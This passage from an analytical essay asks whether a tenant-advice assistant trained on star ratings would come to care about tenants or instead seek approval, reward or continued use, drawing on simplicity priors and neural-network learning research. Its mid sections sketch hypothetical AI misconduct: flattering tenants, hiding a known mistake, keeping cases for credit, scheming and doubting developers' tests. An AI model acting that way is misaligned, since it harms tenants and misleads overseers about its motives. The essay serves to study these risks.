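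A simplicity bias strong enough to make differences in goal length matter would also have strange consequences. If "maximise hydrogen" had the shortest address of any long-term goal, training should produce schemers that want hydrogen, even if training had nothing to do with hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions. One could avoid them by supposing that concepts prominent in training become easier to turn into goals. That would shorten the intended goal, but it would also shorten reward, since both are prominent. For an assistant trained on tenants' ratings, welfare and approval would both become shorter goals, so length would give little reason to expect one over the other.

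### How a flawed reward favours approval

In Mallen and Shlegeris's theory, reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to high scores, so a motive gains influence if the actions it produces in training cause it to be strengthened. We can often predict whether a motive will gain influence without knowing the actions in detail, by asking how well a competent AI with that motive would score.

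Mallen and Shlegeris take the example of a programming assistant whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another AI model. An assistant that wants its code to pass the correct tests will do well. But if some tests contain mistakes, an assistant that wants reward will do better, because it will write code that passes those too.

The charity could make the same mistake with star ratings. Suppose it trains the assistant on 1,000 messages and uses each tenant's rating as the reward. In 950 cases, the reply that is best for the tenant also gets the highest rating. In the other 50, tenants give more stars to a reply that tells them what they hope to hear. A caring assistant gets the top rating 950 times, while an assistant that seeks approval gets it every time. Training therefore strengthens both motives in the 950 cases but only approval-seeking in the other 50.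 Even if the charity sincerely wanted a caring assistant, that wish affects training only through the ratings and whatever else the charity puts into the process.

A mixture of drives could also earn top ratings. The assistant might care about tenants who need repairs, flatter those who are quarrelling with a neighbour, and keep its answers short for tenants who dislike reading. Such a mixture is penalised for its complexity, because describing it means describing each drive and when each takes over. It also does badly on new kinds of message that none of its drives suit. If the assistant already knows what would earn a good rating there, training will strengthen whatever broader motive uses that knowledge. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to language models, which learn general patterns in text more than they memorise particular passages, because the patterns help in more places.

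The penalty is small if training is narrow. If developers compute reward in only a few ways, a mixture with one motive for each would score as well as anything else. Care for tenants could be part of such a mixture, just as sympathy seems to be part of human motivation. The care hypothesis would then be true of only some of the assistant's replies.

High scores alone don't decide the outcome. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their theory to Bayesian inference, where selection pressure is the evidence and everything else that shapes a network is the prior. Many current models probably never try some of the tricks that would have earned more reward, so they don't learn them, and their behaviour stays closer to what they learned from text. The prior could favour care, since developers describe the character they want and much human writing is about people who help one another. Whether that outweighs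 50 flattering replies in every 1,000 depends on how long and how hard the charity trains the model. The theory also leaves out what an AI might conclude by reflecting on its own motives, which could matter more as AIs become more capable.

### Goals close to reward

Mallen developed the idea in *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. "Fitness" means a motive's tendency to gain influence through training. An AI might seek reward for a whole task, seek only the later reward that follows from its present action, or want to be the system that developers end up using. According to the essay, anyone who finds the wish for reward plausible should take the others about as seriously, because all of them are simple goals that apply in every situation.

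Seeking reward for its own sake is a simple motive other than care, and it needs no reasoning that training doesn't use. A schemer has to keep track of a condition, roughly "seek reward while this serves my long-term goal, and otherwise stop". If the "otherwise" case never arises in training, the part of the network that handles it may weaken until it is lost, leaving an AI that seeks reward for its own sake. This is a reason to expect fewer motives that treat help as a means to some distant end, but not a reason to expect care in their place.

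Sober and Wilson's point about beliefs applies to an assistant that seeks reward. Such an assistant helps a tenant because it believes that helping will score well, an extra step that a caring assistant doesn't need. If scores always matched welfare, this step would add length and gain nothing, and care would be the simpler way to earn the same reward. But when the grading is flawed, an assistant with accurate beliefs about the graders can pick out the 50 tenants who prefer flattery, and the extra step then justifies its added length. So the comparison between care and reward depends on how good the grading was, which the charity can investigate without examining the assistant.

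Redwood Research reports signs of motives like reward-seeking in some current models, but considers it far from certain that such motives will arise and expects real ones to be impure. Cheating on a test is weak evidence for any particular one of these motives, because the model may want reward, want to look successful, or just have a habit of cheating on tests of that sort.

### Cases in which the motives come apart

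A defender of care can accept all this and still argue that the rival motives explain the assistant's conduct less well than care does. The rivals predict the same replies as care only when the replies that serve the user's welfare also earn approval and reward.

In one case, a tenant with damp in his flat has decided to stop paying rent and wants the assistant to agree, although under his lease this would let the landlord evict him. He gave one star to an adviser who warned him, and he will rate this conversation too. In a second case, a tenant gives five stars and the rating closes, and then the assistant notices that it gave her an outdated number for emergency repairs. She hasn't complained, and a correction can't raise the rating. This case parallels the one about Suzie's concert tickets, because the assistant already has the approval and can keep it without helping. In a third case,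 a member of staff could arrange a repair sooner than the assistant could, but would get the credit.

| Motive | Tenant who wants to withhold rent | Mistake found after the rating closes | Colleague who could help sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Warns him and suggests another way to get the damp fixed | Sends the right number | Hands over the case |
| Approval from tenants | Agrees with him | Keeps quiet | Keeps the case if the tenant will thank whoever solves it |
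| Reward | Agrees if his stars are the reward, warns him if a lawyer does the grading | Keeps quiet | Keeps the case if it scores for solved cases |
| Help as a means to staying in use | Warns him if the charity would hear of an eviction | Sends the number if the charity might trace the mistake | Keeps the case if the charity counts solved cases |

A few such cases can outweigh a substantial difference in length. In the worked example, welfare took 150 bits. Suppose approval takes only 130, since a rating is a single number, and that the planner is the same. Under the simplicity prior, the 20-bit difference favours approval by about a million to one. Now suppose that in cases of conflict the honest reply has a probability of 95% under care and 5% under approval. Each honest reply then multiplies the odds in favour of care by 19, or about 4.2 bits, so five of them more than offset the 20 bits.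 A flattering reply would shift the odds towards approval by the same amount. The thousands of messages for which both motives predict the same reply don't change the odds. A charity could therefore have a very long record of good service that contains almost no evidence about which motive produced it.

Someone who defends the approval hypothesis can revise it, much as egoists revise theirs. Perhaps the assistant wants the approval that tenants would give once they had seen how things turned out. This predicts the warning about the rent. If the extra clause takes 30 bits, it becomes worthwhile after eight honest replies, but the revised motive then needs 160 bits and care needs 150. Simplicity now favours care by about a thousand to one, though a change of language could easily reverse a ten-bit lead. Further revisions bring the rival even closer to care. If the assistant wants whatever would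 be approved of by a fully informed person who wished only the best for the tenant, the description of its motive already includes care.

Explaining the help as a means to another end has a different weakness. This kind of motive needs a further goal and reasoning that connects that goal to the tenant's boiler, and Carlsmith notes that such reasoning might take extra parameters. If it makes each such motive ten bits longer than care, each is about a thousand times less probable under the simplicity prior. But helping tenants might serve many ends, and a thousand such motives would together have about as much prior weight as care. The defender has a better argument from conduct, as before. An assistant that helps in order to stay in use has no reason to keep helping once it learns that the charity will replace it next week regardless.

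These tests work only if the assistant believes the situation is what it appears to be. Redwood Research discusses "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. An AI that wants reward should accept, even though accepting will lead developers to try to remove that tendency. An AI that wants to stay in use should refuse, and so should a caring one, so a refusal can't distinguish between them. An AI may also doubt that the offer is genuine, and if developers train it on these tests, it may learn to disbelieve such offers. Batson's colleagues had a similar problem, because they needed students to believe that nobody would hear of it if they refused to help a lonely young woman. They had the students learn of her loneliness and of the chance to help her from two apparently unrelated sources. An AI that has learned a lot about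 how developers test AIs may be harder to convince than those students.

The same essay describes a possibility that is not clearly care or one of its rivals. Training might produce an AI that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe that users want whatever earns a reward. Like an approval-seeker, it would tell the man with damp to stop paying his rent, but it would think it was serving him. Comparing goals by length would miss this fault, because the fault is in the AI's beliefs about what he wants. The charity could test for it by trying to persuade the assistant that he would rather hear the truth. If the assistant is of this kind, its advice should improve even though his rating of the advice will not.

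## The objection that neural networks need not learn the simpler motive

If the charity's assistant is a neural network, training produced whatever motive it has. The relevant prior probability that it cares about tenants is therefore the share of training runs that would end in a caring network if the charity repeated the training from different random weights. If most runs would end in a collection of rules, or in a wish for high ratings, the assistant probably has one of those, even if a concern for tenants can be stated in a few words of English.

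This version of the objection helps defenders of care, because researchers can test which solutions a network reaches easily. Many of them report that training favours "simple" solutions, but they do not all define "simple" the same way.

### Five kinds of simplicity

The table of 1,024 actions, the list of 40 rules, and the calculation that estimates each tenant's welfare all give tenants identical replies. Researchers would say the three programs compute the same function, meaning the same complete matching of inputs to outputs, whatever mechanism produces it. Their ranking by simplicity depends on which measure of simplicity is used.

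| Kind of simplicity | A solution is simpler if | How it ranks the three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple function | Some short program could reproduce its outputs | A tie, because the replies are identical |
| Short program | Its own mechanism takes few bits to write down | Welfare calculation (350 bits), then rules (720), then table (2,048) |
| Small weights | The connections in the network are few or weak | It could favour the rules |
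| Fast computation | It needs few steps in sequence | Probably the table or the rules |
| Ease of learning | A network reaches it from few examples | It depends on the training messages |

The entry for small weights is based on how engineers usually keep weights small, by adding a training penalty that grows with the square of each weight. If a single connection of strength 4 carries the welfare estimate to the reply, the penalty is 16. Four connections of strength 1, each from a different rule, can have the same combined effect with a penalty of 4. The penalty therefore favours many weak influences over one strong one, though a network could also lower the penalty by keeping several copies of its welfare estimate, each weakly connected to the reply.

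Speed favours rules because a network processes its input one layer at a time, but all the units in a layer work at once, so it could check 40 rules side by side. The welfare calculation takes more layers because it has to work out how the tenant would fare after each action before it can compare the actions. A network might also learn a rule about boilers from a few dozen messages about boilers, whereas a welfare estimate could draw on every message but might be of little use until the network has learned most of it.

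### What random networks compute

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that networks favour simple functions. Its main network received seven yes/no inputs and gave one yes/no answer, much like a smaller version of the charity's ten facts. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers set the weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. Simple functions appeared repeatedly, although almost certainly no function would have appeared twice if all had been equally likely. A function's frequency fell roughly as 2^(−K), where K is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity.

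This simplicity prior is a measured property of networks rather than an observer's assumption. Its strength matters because the number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K. A fall of 2^(−K) in each function's frequency cancels that growth, so a random network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If the frequency fell only as 2^(−K/2), functions of complexity 100 would together be about a trillion times as likely as functions of complexity 20.

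Mingard and colleagues tested whether this bias is what makes networks predict well by weakening it, which they did by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit each training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. Networks with the strong bias predicted simple target functions well. Networks with the weaker bias did much worse, even though they still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

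Mingard and colleagues could also predict fairly accurately how complex a function trained networks would learn. They multiplied how often each level of complexity occurred in random networks by how well functions of that complexity fit the data. Ordinary training thus behaved much like drawing random weights until a network fit the data. Larger networks trained on images of digits and everyday objects showed the same pattern.

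For the charity, the result gives some reason to expect that a trained assistant's replies will continue a simple pattern in new cases, such as that of the deaf tenant who could not use the repair line. It is not evidence about the mechanism that produces those replies. Whether care is the simple pattern depends on how simplicity is measured. Mingard and colleagues estimated K with a compression method based on repeated stretches in a list of outputs. By that measure, the binary digits of π look random, although a short program can print them. Replies that depend on weighing a tenant's health, debts and family might look just as irregular. The researchers found similar results with other measures of complexity, but they expect that much of the success of models like GPT-4 comes from training biases other than the one toward simplicity.

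### Length as volume

The frequency of a function in random networks is the share of possible weight settings that compute it. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, build a description length on a closely related idea. In their code, a hypothesis takes

log₂ (total volume of weight settings / volume of settings that give nearly the same predictions)

bits. A solution that fills a thousandth of the space therefore takes about ten bits, however long it would be in English.

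Urdshals and colleagues needed a new code because the classical theory of MDL assumes that every setting of a model's parameters makes different predictions, which is not true of neural networks. If a network's output depends only on the product of two weights, then 2 and 3 give the same predictions as 1 and 6, and a sender does not have to specify which pair it used. Singular learning theory, which studies such models, replaces the number of parameters with the learning coefficient, λ. They prove that some two-part code exceeds the ideal length by about λ log n after n examples. In the classical case λ is half the number of parameters, but in a network it can be far smaller.

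In tests on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, models with higher estimates of λ were harder to compress. When the researchers compressed the models by rounding their weights, the relation was close to linear over much of training. We can therefore estimate description length in this sense for a real language model, at least for the model as a whole.

People who say that care is simple mean that it can be described in few words, but simplicity here is measured by the volume of weight space that a solution fills. A solution fills more volume if it still works when its weights are slightly wrong, so tolerance of errors counts as simplicity, and two programs of equal length can differ in it. A set of overlapping rules, in which one rule can make up for errors in another, might fill more volume than a single welfare estimate on which every reply depends. The theorem does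 not connect volume to the length of a motive in words, and it does not describe how ordinary training changes the weights.

### Small weights and short programs

A more recent theorem does connect weights to programs. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers networks that send their data through the same layers repeatedly until they finish, and whose weights can take only a fixed set of values. If the smallest nonzero weight has size 1, the theorem says that for functions of growing complexity,

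smallest total weight needed to compute f ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where the ratio of the two sides approaches one.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A program describes a network by listing its nonzero weights. Most of the program's length goes to their positions, each of which takes about as many bits as the logarithm of the number of nonzero weights. In the other direction, Musat encodes a program in the pattern of which weights are zero, so each nonzero weight stores that many bits by its position alone. If the formula held exactly at small sizes, a function of complexity 1,024 would need a total weight of about 102.

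The theorem gives defenders of the caring motive a mechanism by which training could favor it. A network of nearly minimal weight cannot store a long table if a much shorter program gives the same replies. Musat also shows that, with a suitable penalty on the weights, the best possible result of training compresses the data nearly as well as the best two-part code.

But a ratio that approaches one can still allow large differences. If two functions have complexities of 1,000,000 and 1,000,100 bits, either might need the smaller weights, although the simplicity prior would make the shorter one about 10^30 times as probable. The theorem also covers only the best network that exists and doesn't show whether training finds it. Musat could not extend the result to probabilities. If one draws the weights of ever larger looped networks independently at random, either almost none of the networks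 have small weights or almost none ever produce output. Most networks in use also lack the repeated layers that the theorem requires.

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) shows that training can fall far short even on a very simple task. The task uses strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network reads a string one letter at a time and predicts what comes next. A short program can solve this for strings of any length by counting up for each a and down for each b. The researchers built a network by hand that does this with a memory of only three numbers.

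They then trained networks of the same design in 3,360 different ways, varying settings such as the amount of data and the penalty on the weights. The best network had seen strings with at most 21 a's in training and handled every string with up to 72. At 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few, and it scored 77.3% on a test with up to 1,500 a's. It had developed a kind of counter that gradually lost part of the count.

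The hand-built network, which is the perfect solution, contains weights of 127. A weight of 127 takes few bits to write down, but its square is 16,129, so a penalty on squared weights counts heavily against the network. At the lowest setting of that penalty, the best score near the hand-built network was about 37,000, against 42 near the trained one, where lower is better. The hand-built network scored better on description length, at about 3,900 against 5,900 for the trained one. The two networks fit the training data almost equally well.

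Small weights can also hold a lot of information. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.02234, which is smaller than 0.1 but takes far more bits to write as a fraction (1,117/50,000 instead of 1/10). Musat's theorem avoids this problem because it assumes that weights can take only a fixed set of values.

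Abudy and colleagues started networks at perfect solutions to test whether training would keep them there. They used six small artificial languages, including matched brackets and a fragment of English. In the three languages where ordinary training was possible, it moved the networks away from the perfect solution and made their predictions worse, with or without a penalty on the weights. An evolutionary search that minimised description length kept the networks' predictions nearly as good or better, and often shortened the networks' descriptions. For the fragment of English, the description shrank from 870 bits to 414, although the network then predicted new sentences about 2% worse than the perfect one. Ordinary training can't minimise description length because it needs a smooth slope to follow, and the number of bits needed to describe a weight jumps up and down as the weight changes.

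These networks are tiny, and Lan and colleagues searched only near their hand-built solution, so a perfect network with small weights might exist elsewhere. Still, their result undermines the inference that if a short solution exists, training found it. A charity whose assistant had an imperfect version of care might notice nothing wrong in familiar kinds of messages.

### How language models do arithmetic

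Large language models offer a more realistic test, because researchers can look for a short algorithm that the model had every opportunity to learn. Children, for example, learn a few steps for adding numbers of any size. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether four language models do something similar when they complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one part of a model with that part's activity on a different sum, and measured how much the answer changed. This located a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance.

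About 200 units in each of the circuit's middle and later layers were enough to produce correct answers. Many of them responded to one recognisable pattern in the numbers. For example, one unit was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made every answer in that range slightly more likely. The model reached the right answer because many units each made that answer more likely. By the researchers' criteria, 91% of the most important units followed patterns of this kind, which they call heuristics. These heuristics were also the main mechanism early in training, so they had not replaced some earlier method.

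Each heuristic links a range of situations to a range of answers, and none contains a procedure for subtraction. The charity's assistant could likewise have hundreds of units that each make some replies slightly more likely when a message mentions an infant, a debt or an angry landlord, and their combined effect could look like concern for tenants.

Later research complicates this account. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits in a range of models, and interprets them as evidence of a structured process rather than heuristics alone. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) finds that the heuristic units in three Llama models mostly behave alike whether a problem appears in symbols, words or code, though less so for division. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a circuit of just 28 units that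 a Llama model uses both for ordinary sums and for adding months, weekdays or hours.

Even that circuit runs several computations side by side. Each works like a clock with a different number of hours, and leaves the answer ambiguous until they are combined. The 2024 finding may therefore describe the parts of a general method, at least for addition. A unit that looks like a narrow rule on its own can belong to a calculation that works in many settings, so finding rule-like units in the charity's assistant would not refute the care hypothesis. But none of these findings clearly shows that a network learns the method a person would find shortest to state, and arithmetic is a more favourable case than welfare because every sum in the training data has one correct answer.

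### What the word "simplicity" leaves unproved

Even if training favours simple solutions in one of these senses, concluding that the simple solution is the right one is a further step. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that recent explanations of why neural networks predict well omit this step.

The objection starts from a well-supported twentieth-century theory of learning. The theory includes a proof that if a learner chooses from a sufficiently limited class of hypotheses, one that fits enough data well will probably fit new data too. This depends on how flexible the class is, not on how short its hypotheses are. Suppose the charity names ten tables of 1,024 arbitrary actions before it sees any replies, and one of them then matches the assistant in a hundred situations. With four possible actions in each situation, the chance that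 a given table would match by luck is 1 in 4^100. The match is therefore excellent evidence for that table, even though it takes 2,048 bits to write out.

Modern networks are too flexible for this theory to explain their success. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks which classify real images well can also fit the same images with random labels. Many researchers therefore say that training picks the simplest network that fits the data, and call this an application of Ockham's razor. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the old theorems concern classes of hypotheses, and that they know of no comparable theorem for single hypotheses. They argue that calling a low weight total or a low Kolmogorov complexity "simple" makes a substantial assumption look like an established principle. They also criticize the work of Mingard and colleagues on these grounds.

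The measurements show fairly directly what training favours in small networks. The criticism applies only to the further claim that what training favours will also turn out to be correct, which Mingard and colleagues support by appealing to structure in the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to defend such a claim. One is to say that the world itself is simple, which they think explains little. Another is to point out that people collect and arrange data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. A third is to assume simplicity only for particular kinds of task.

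A defender of the care hypothesis has to show that training favours solutions that are simple in some sense, and that tracking tenants' welfare is simple in that same sense. The fact that "do what is best for the tenant" is a short sentence doesn't support either claim.

### Coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested what happens when a simple solution competes with a better one. They gave networks images of handwritten digits and had them classify each digit as below five or not. The digit's shape determines the answer, but the images were also coloured. In one group, digits below five were green and the rest were red, and in another group the colours were reversed. When three quarters of the images came from one group, a network could be right 75% of the time from colour alone.

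Colour is much easier to learn than the shapes of ten handwritten digits. Marty and colleagues measured ease of learning in bits by imagining a sender who transmits the answers in batches, encoding each batch with a network trained on the answers already sent. Early answers take many bits because the network has learned little. The description length of the solution is the number of extra bits used compared with what the fully trained network would have needed. To measure this for one cue, they shuffled the other cues so that only that one carried information.

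These lengths and the cues' error rates together predict when networks should switch from one cue to the other. The networks switched from colour to shape as the number of training images grew, at about the predicted training set size.

A second experiment showed the opposite danger. The researchers made the two groups equally large, so that colour alone carried no information, and flipped 15% of the answers, so that shape was right only 85% of the time. They also added a column of dots to each image, using 50 different patterns for each group. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify an image's group and then use the colour to get the answer exactly. Networks trained on a moderate number of images relied on shape, but those trained on many learned the patterns and used shape much less, which would make them fail on images from a new group with unfamiliar patterns.

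Marty and colleagues varied how reliable the cues were and how many patterns the network had to memorise. Across these versions, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, every network was small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and learned from scratch. The networks also shifted gradually from one cue to another, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change. The theory considers only solutions that use one kind of cue at a time, and welfare is unlikely to separate cleanly from the things that accompany it.

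### Crude proxies for welfare

Many features of the charity's work could play the same role as colour. A sympathetic tone, a promise of quick action or a long and thorough reply usually accompanies good help and is easier to recognise than help itself. A preference for easy solutions may therefore favour such a proxy over welfare, for the same reason that it favours welfare over a thousand separate rules. Mingard and colleagues saw something similar in their small networks, where those with the strong bias most often learned a simpler function than the intended one.

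Invented figures can illustrate this. Suppose the charity trains its assistant to predict whether raters will approve of a reply. Sympathetic tone predicts their verdict in 80% of cases, and the tenant's welfare predicts it in 95%. In the remaining 5%, raters prefer flattery, so a network that also learned who likes flattery would always be right. Encoding a verdict takes an average of 0.72 bits using tone, 0.29 using welfare and none using full knowledge of the raters. Suppose also that welfare takes 1,000 more bits to learn than tone, and full knowledge of the raters takes 5,000 more than welfare.

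With these figures, tone has the shortest total description up to about 2,300 verdicts, welfare from there to about 17,500, and pleasing raters after that. A charity that wanted an assistant guided by welfare would have to stop training between those two points. But welfare may never have the shortest description. If it takes 5,000 bits more than tone, and pleasing raters takes only 1,000 bits more than welfare, the shortest solution changes directly from tone to pleasing raters at about 8,300 verdicts.

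The charity can change these numbers because they depend on its training data as well as the network. It could include more cases in which a sympathetic reply is bad for the tenant, which would make the proxy less accurate and so worse at compressing the data. It could also have independent advisers correct the verdicts that reward flattery, so that extra data no longer counted against the welfare motive.

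### What pretraining changes

A natural reply is that the charity's assistant starts from pretrained weights, so it should need few verdicts to learn to track welfare. There is good evidence that pretrained models can learn new tasks with very little adjustment. Urdshals and colleagues cite a case from 2021 in which adjusting just 200 numbers was enough to fine-tune a language model with 335 million parameters to within 90% of its full performance on a task. The model must already have learned most of what it needed during pretraining. If the same is true of welfare, the ranking of solutions in a network trained from scratch may be a poor guide to what happens in a pretrained one.

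But pretraining also teaches a model what sympathy sounds like and whom flattery pleases. Suppose it cuts every difference in the invented example to a hundredth of its size, so that a solution based on welfare takes ten bits more to describe than one based on tone, and one based on knowledge of the raters takes 50 bits more than welfare. Welfare then overtakes tone after only 23 verdicts, consistent with the reply, but knowledge of the raters overtakes welfare after about 175. A charity that fine-tuned its assistant on several thousand uncorrected verdicts would be far past the point where welfare was the shortest solution.

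Pretraining therefore favours a caring motive most if it simplifies the representation of welfare more than that of its rivals. It might do this if the text describes people's needs more fully and consistently than it describes raters' habits. The experiments with coloured digits can't test this, because none of those networks was pretrained.

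## How much information it takes to specify someone's welfare

The worked example gave the welfare objective an invented length of 150 bits, and care and the 40 rules came out nearly equal over all 1,024 situations. If it takes many thousands of bits to say what is good for a tenant, the caring motive is no longer the shorter explanation.

### The case that welfare has no short description

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, argues that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. His essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about any outcome its user specifies. Your mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so you specify that she end up as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If you forbid explosions, she falls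 out of a window and breaks her neck. Each correction excludes one bad outcome and makes the wish longer, bringing it closer to a table of your judgments on every possible outcome.

These corrections are a rule set, so the story counts against rules too. But Yudkowsky also denies that anything short could replace them. He accepts that some finite description would cover all the judgments a person would make, but says it would still be large.

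In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky gives three reasons to doubt that a short description of human values would be enough. First, people value many things that do not reduce to one another. He cites a list by the philosopher William Frankena that includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, friendship, freedom and self-expression. An agent that wanted only happiness might give people a little more freedom if it had no better option, but a powerful one would prefer to fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness. Second, most long strings have no description much shorter than themselves, so attempts to reduce all value to a simple principle will probably fail. Third, value is fragile. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of value might achieve nothing worthwhile if, for instance, the missing 50 bytes included the requirement that somebody be conscious. A shorter LessWrong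 page with the same title compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number.

The second reason is the weakest. Human values are not a randomly chosen string, and a short program can produce very intricate results. Yudkowsky concedes that a fairly simple program might pick out human value by re-running evolution many times until something like humanity appeared. He excludes this program because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. But Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so on the strict definition human value could be simple.

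Fragility also depends on how much power an agent has. The Outcome Pump can choose any future that physics allows, while the charity's assistant chooses among four replies. A rough account of welfare that would be disastrous if the Pump used it might lead the assistant to the wrong reply in only a few situations.

### Whose welfare, and for how long

Even a rough account of welfare has to take sides on questions that philosophers dispute. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when people get what they want, or what they would want if well informed. Others defend a list of goods, such as friendship and knowledge, that benefit a person whether or not she wants them. Suppose an old man's damp flat is bad for his lungs, but he refuses to move because his friends live on the same staircase. If his welfare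 depends only on his desires, the assistant should help him stay. If health and friendship both count in their own right, the assistant has to weigh them and may reach a different answer.

The care hypothesis covers everyone the agent affects, including the man's neighbours, his landlord and the tenants behind him in the queue for repairs. An observer also has to specify whether the assistant looks a week or ten years ahead, and what it does when tenants' interests conflict, for example whether it adds up everyone's welfare or puts the worst-off person first.

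Suppose there are four theories of welfare, eight ways to say whose welfare counts, eight time periods to consider and sixteen ways to settle conflicts. That makes 4,096 versions of the care hypothesis, and choosing one takes only 12 bits. Describing the options takes far more, because a phrase like "everyone in the household, until the lease ends" is short only for a reader who already knows what households and leases are.

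### Pointing to a concept the agent already has

Yudkowsky's thesis includes a condition: the AI must act well without looking any further at human beings. A language model has already learned a great deal about them from text. For such an agent, the relevant quantity is the conditional complexity K(care given W), the length of the shortest program that specifies care when it can also read the agent's world model, W. If W already contains a concept of welfare, that program may need little more than the concept's address, as in Carlsmith's imaginary database. The two measures are related by

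K(care) ≤ K(W) + K(care given W) + c,

where c is a small constant. An assistant that understands tenants' messages needs a world model whatever its motive is, so K(W) adds the same amount to both hypotheses and cancels out.

Yudkowsky could accept this. In a 2024 preface, he writes that his essay bears on the complexity of what one has to get an AI to *want*, and he rejects the reading that it was about what an AI could understand or predict.

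Conditional complexity also removes some of the freedom to choose a convenient language, because the agent's own concepts supply the language. But an observer would have to know what those concepts are. A network might have different concepts from people, with no single one that matches welfare. The address would then be longer, because it would have to specify how to combine several concepts.

A world model shortens the description of the rules in the same way. Suppose the assistant's world model has about a million concepts, so that naming one takes 20 bits. Care then takes 20 bits for welfare, 200 for the planner and 374 for exceptions, or 594 in all. The 40 rules took 720 bits, but that figure assumed that someone had already supplied the ten facts. Naming those facts adds 200 bits, for a total of 920. So far the world model has shortened the description of care much more than that of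 the rules.

But besides facts like "there is an infant" and "the heating is off", rules for this assistant can mention emergencies, vulnerable people and bad faith. Suppose 12 rules, each with two conditions of this richer kind, could replace the 40. At 47 bits each, they would take 564 bits. If they reproduced every reply, they would be 30 bits shorter than care. If they were wrong as often as care is, they would need another 374 bits for exceptions, making them 344 bits longer than care. So even with a rich world model, which description is shorter depends on how well a few rules in ordinary human concepts can match good conduct.

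### What the pointer picks out

A model trained on human writing probably has concepts of what is good for a tenant, what the tenant thinks is good for him, what a charity's handbook calls his welfare, and what most people would say about his case. The addresses of these concepts may all be about equally long, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer the concept of what is good for the tenant.

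An assistant that aims at a tenant's welfare and one that aims at what people call welfare would give the same reply to most messages. Their replies differ when people are wrong about welfare. Suppose every handbook recommends a certain spray for mould, and the assistant learns from a new safety report that the spray is harmful in small rooms. If its objective is the tenant's welfare, it should stop recommending the spray immediately, but if its objective is what people call welfare, it should continue until opinion changes. People's opinions about welfare are detailed enough that someone could spend years studying them, unlike the crude proxies that networks learn as shortcuts, such as a sympathetic tone.

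Those opinions may not even be stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which examines training AI on human judgments, suggests that people might agree more with one of the statements "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" than the other, though it treats the two as logically equivalent. A model trained on the principles people endorse could then learn to satisfy those principles without learning what people value. Yudkowsky thinks morality has no simple core, so he would expect an AI that gave surprisingly good moral answers to have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it.

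### Predicting moral choices with a few weights

Researchers have tried to describe people's moral choices with a small number of weights. Much of the data comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The groups are drawn from 20 kinds of character, including children, doctors, criminals and dogs.

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes the scenarios with 18 abstract features, such as being old or being a doctor. Its model gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights for each outcome, and predicts that people are more likely to choose the outcome with the higher total. The researchers assumed that people in the same group have similar weights, so the model could combine a few answers from one person with what it had learned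 from the others. They took samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 respondents who had each made 13 decisions, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Predictions improved when the model used abstract features instead of a separate weight for every character, and when it allowed for differences between individuals. However, they compared the model only with simpler versions of itself, so the results don't show how much it missed.

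Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, compared four models on 15,226,477 decisions about pedestrians. The first added up a value for each character saved. The second contained only two duties, with a penalty for swerving and another for saving people who were crossing illegally. The third combined the first two models, and the fourth was a neural network that could learn almost any pattern.

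| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two duties only | 63.0% |
| Values of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Values and two duties (22 parameters) | 75.6% |
| The same, after four rounds of added principles | 76.8% |
| Neural network (over 3,000 parameters) | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is a ceiling, calculated from the same answers that it predicts. The 22-parameter model comes within five percentage points of it, which suggests that these choices are highly compressible. But the larger model, the network, is better by description length. Agrawal and colleagues' fit scores imply that it needs roughly 0.04 fewer bits per decision than the 22-parameter model. If each parameter takes ten bits, this saving offsets the length of the network's extra 3,000 or so parameters after about 800,000 decisions, and the data contain far more.

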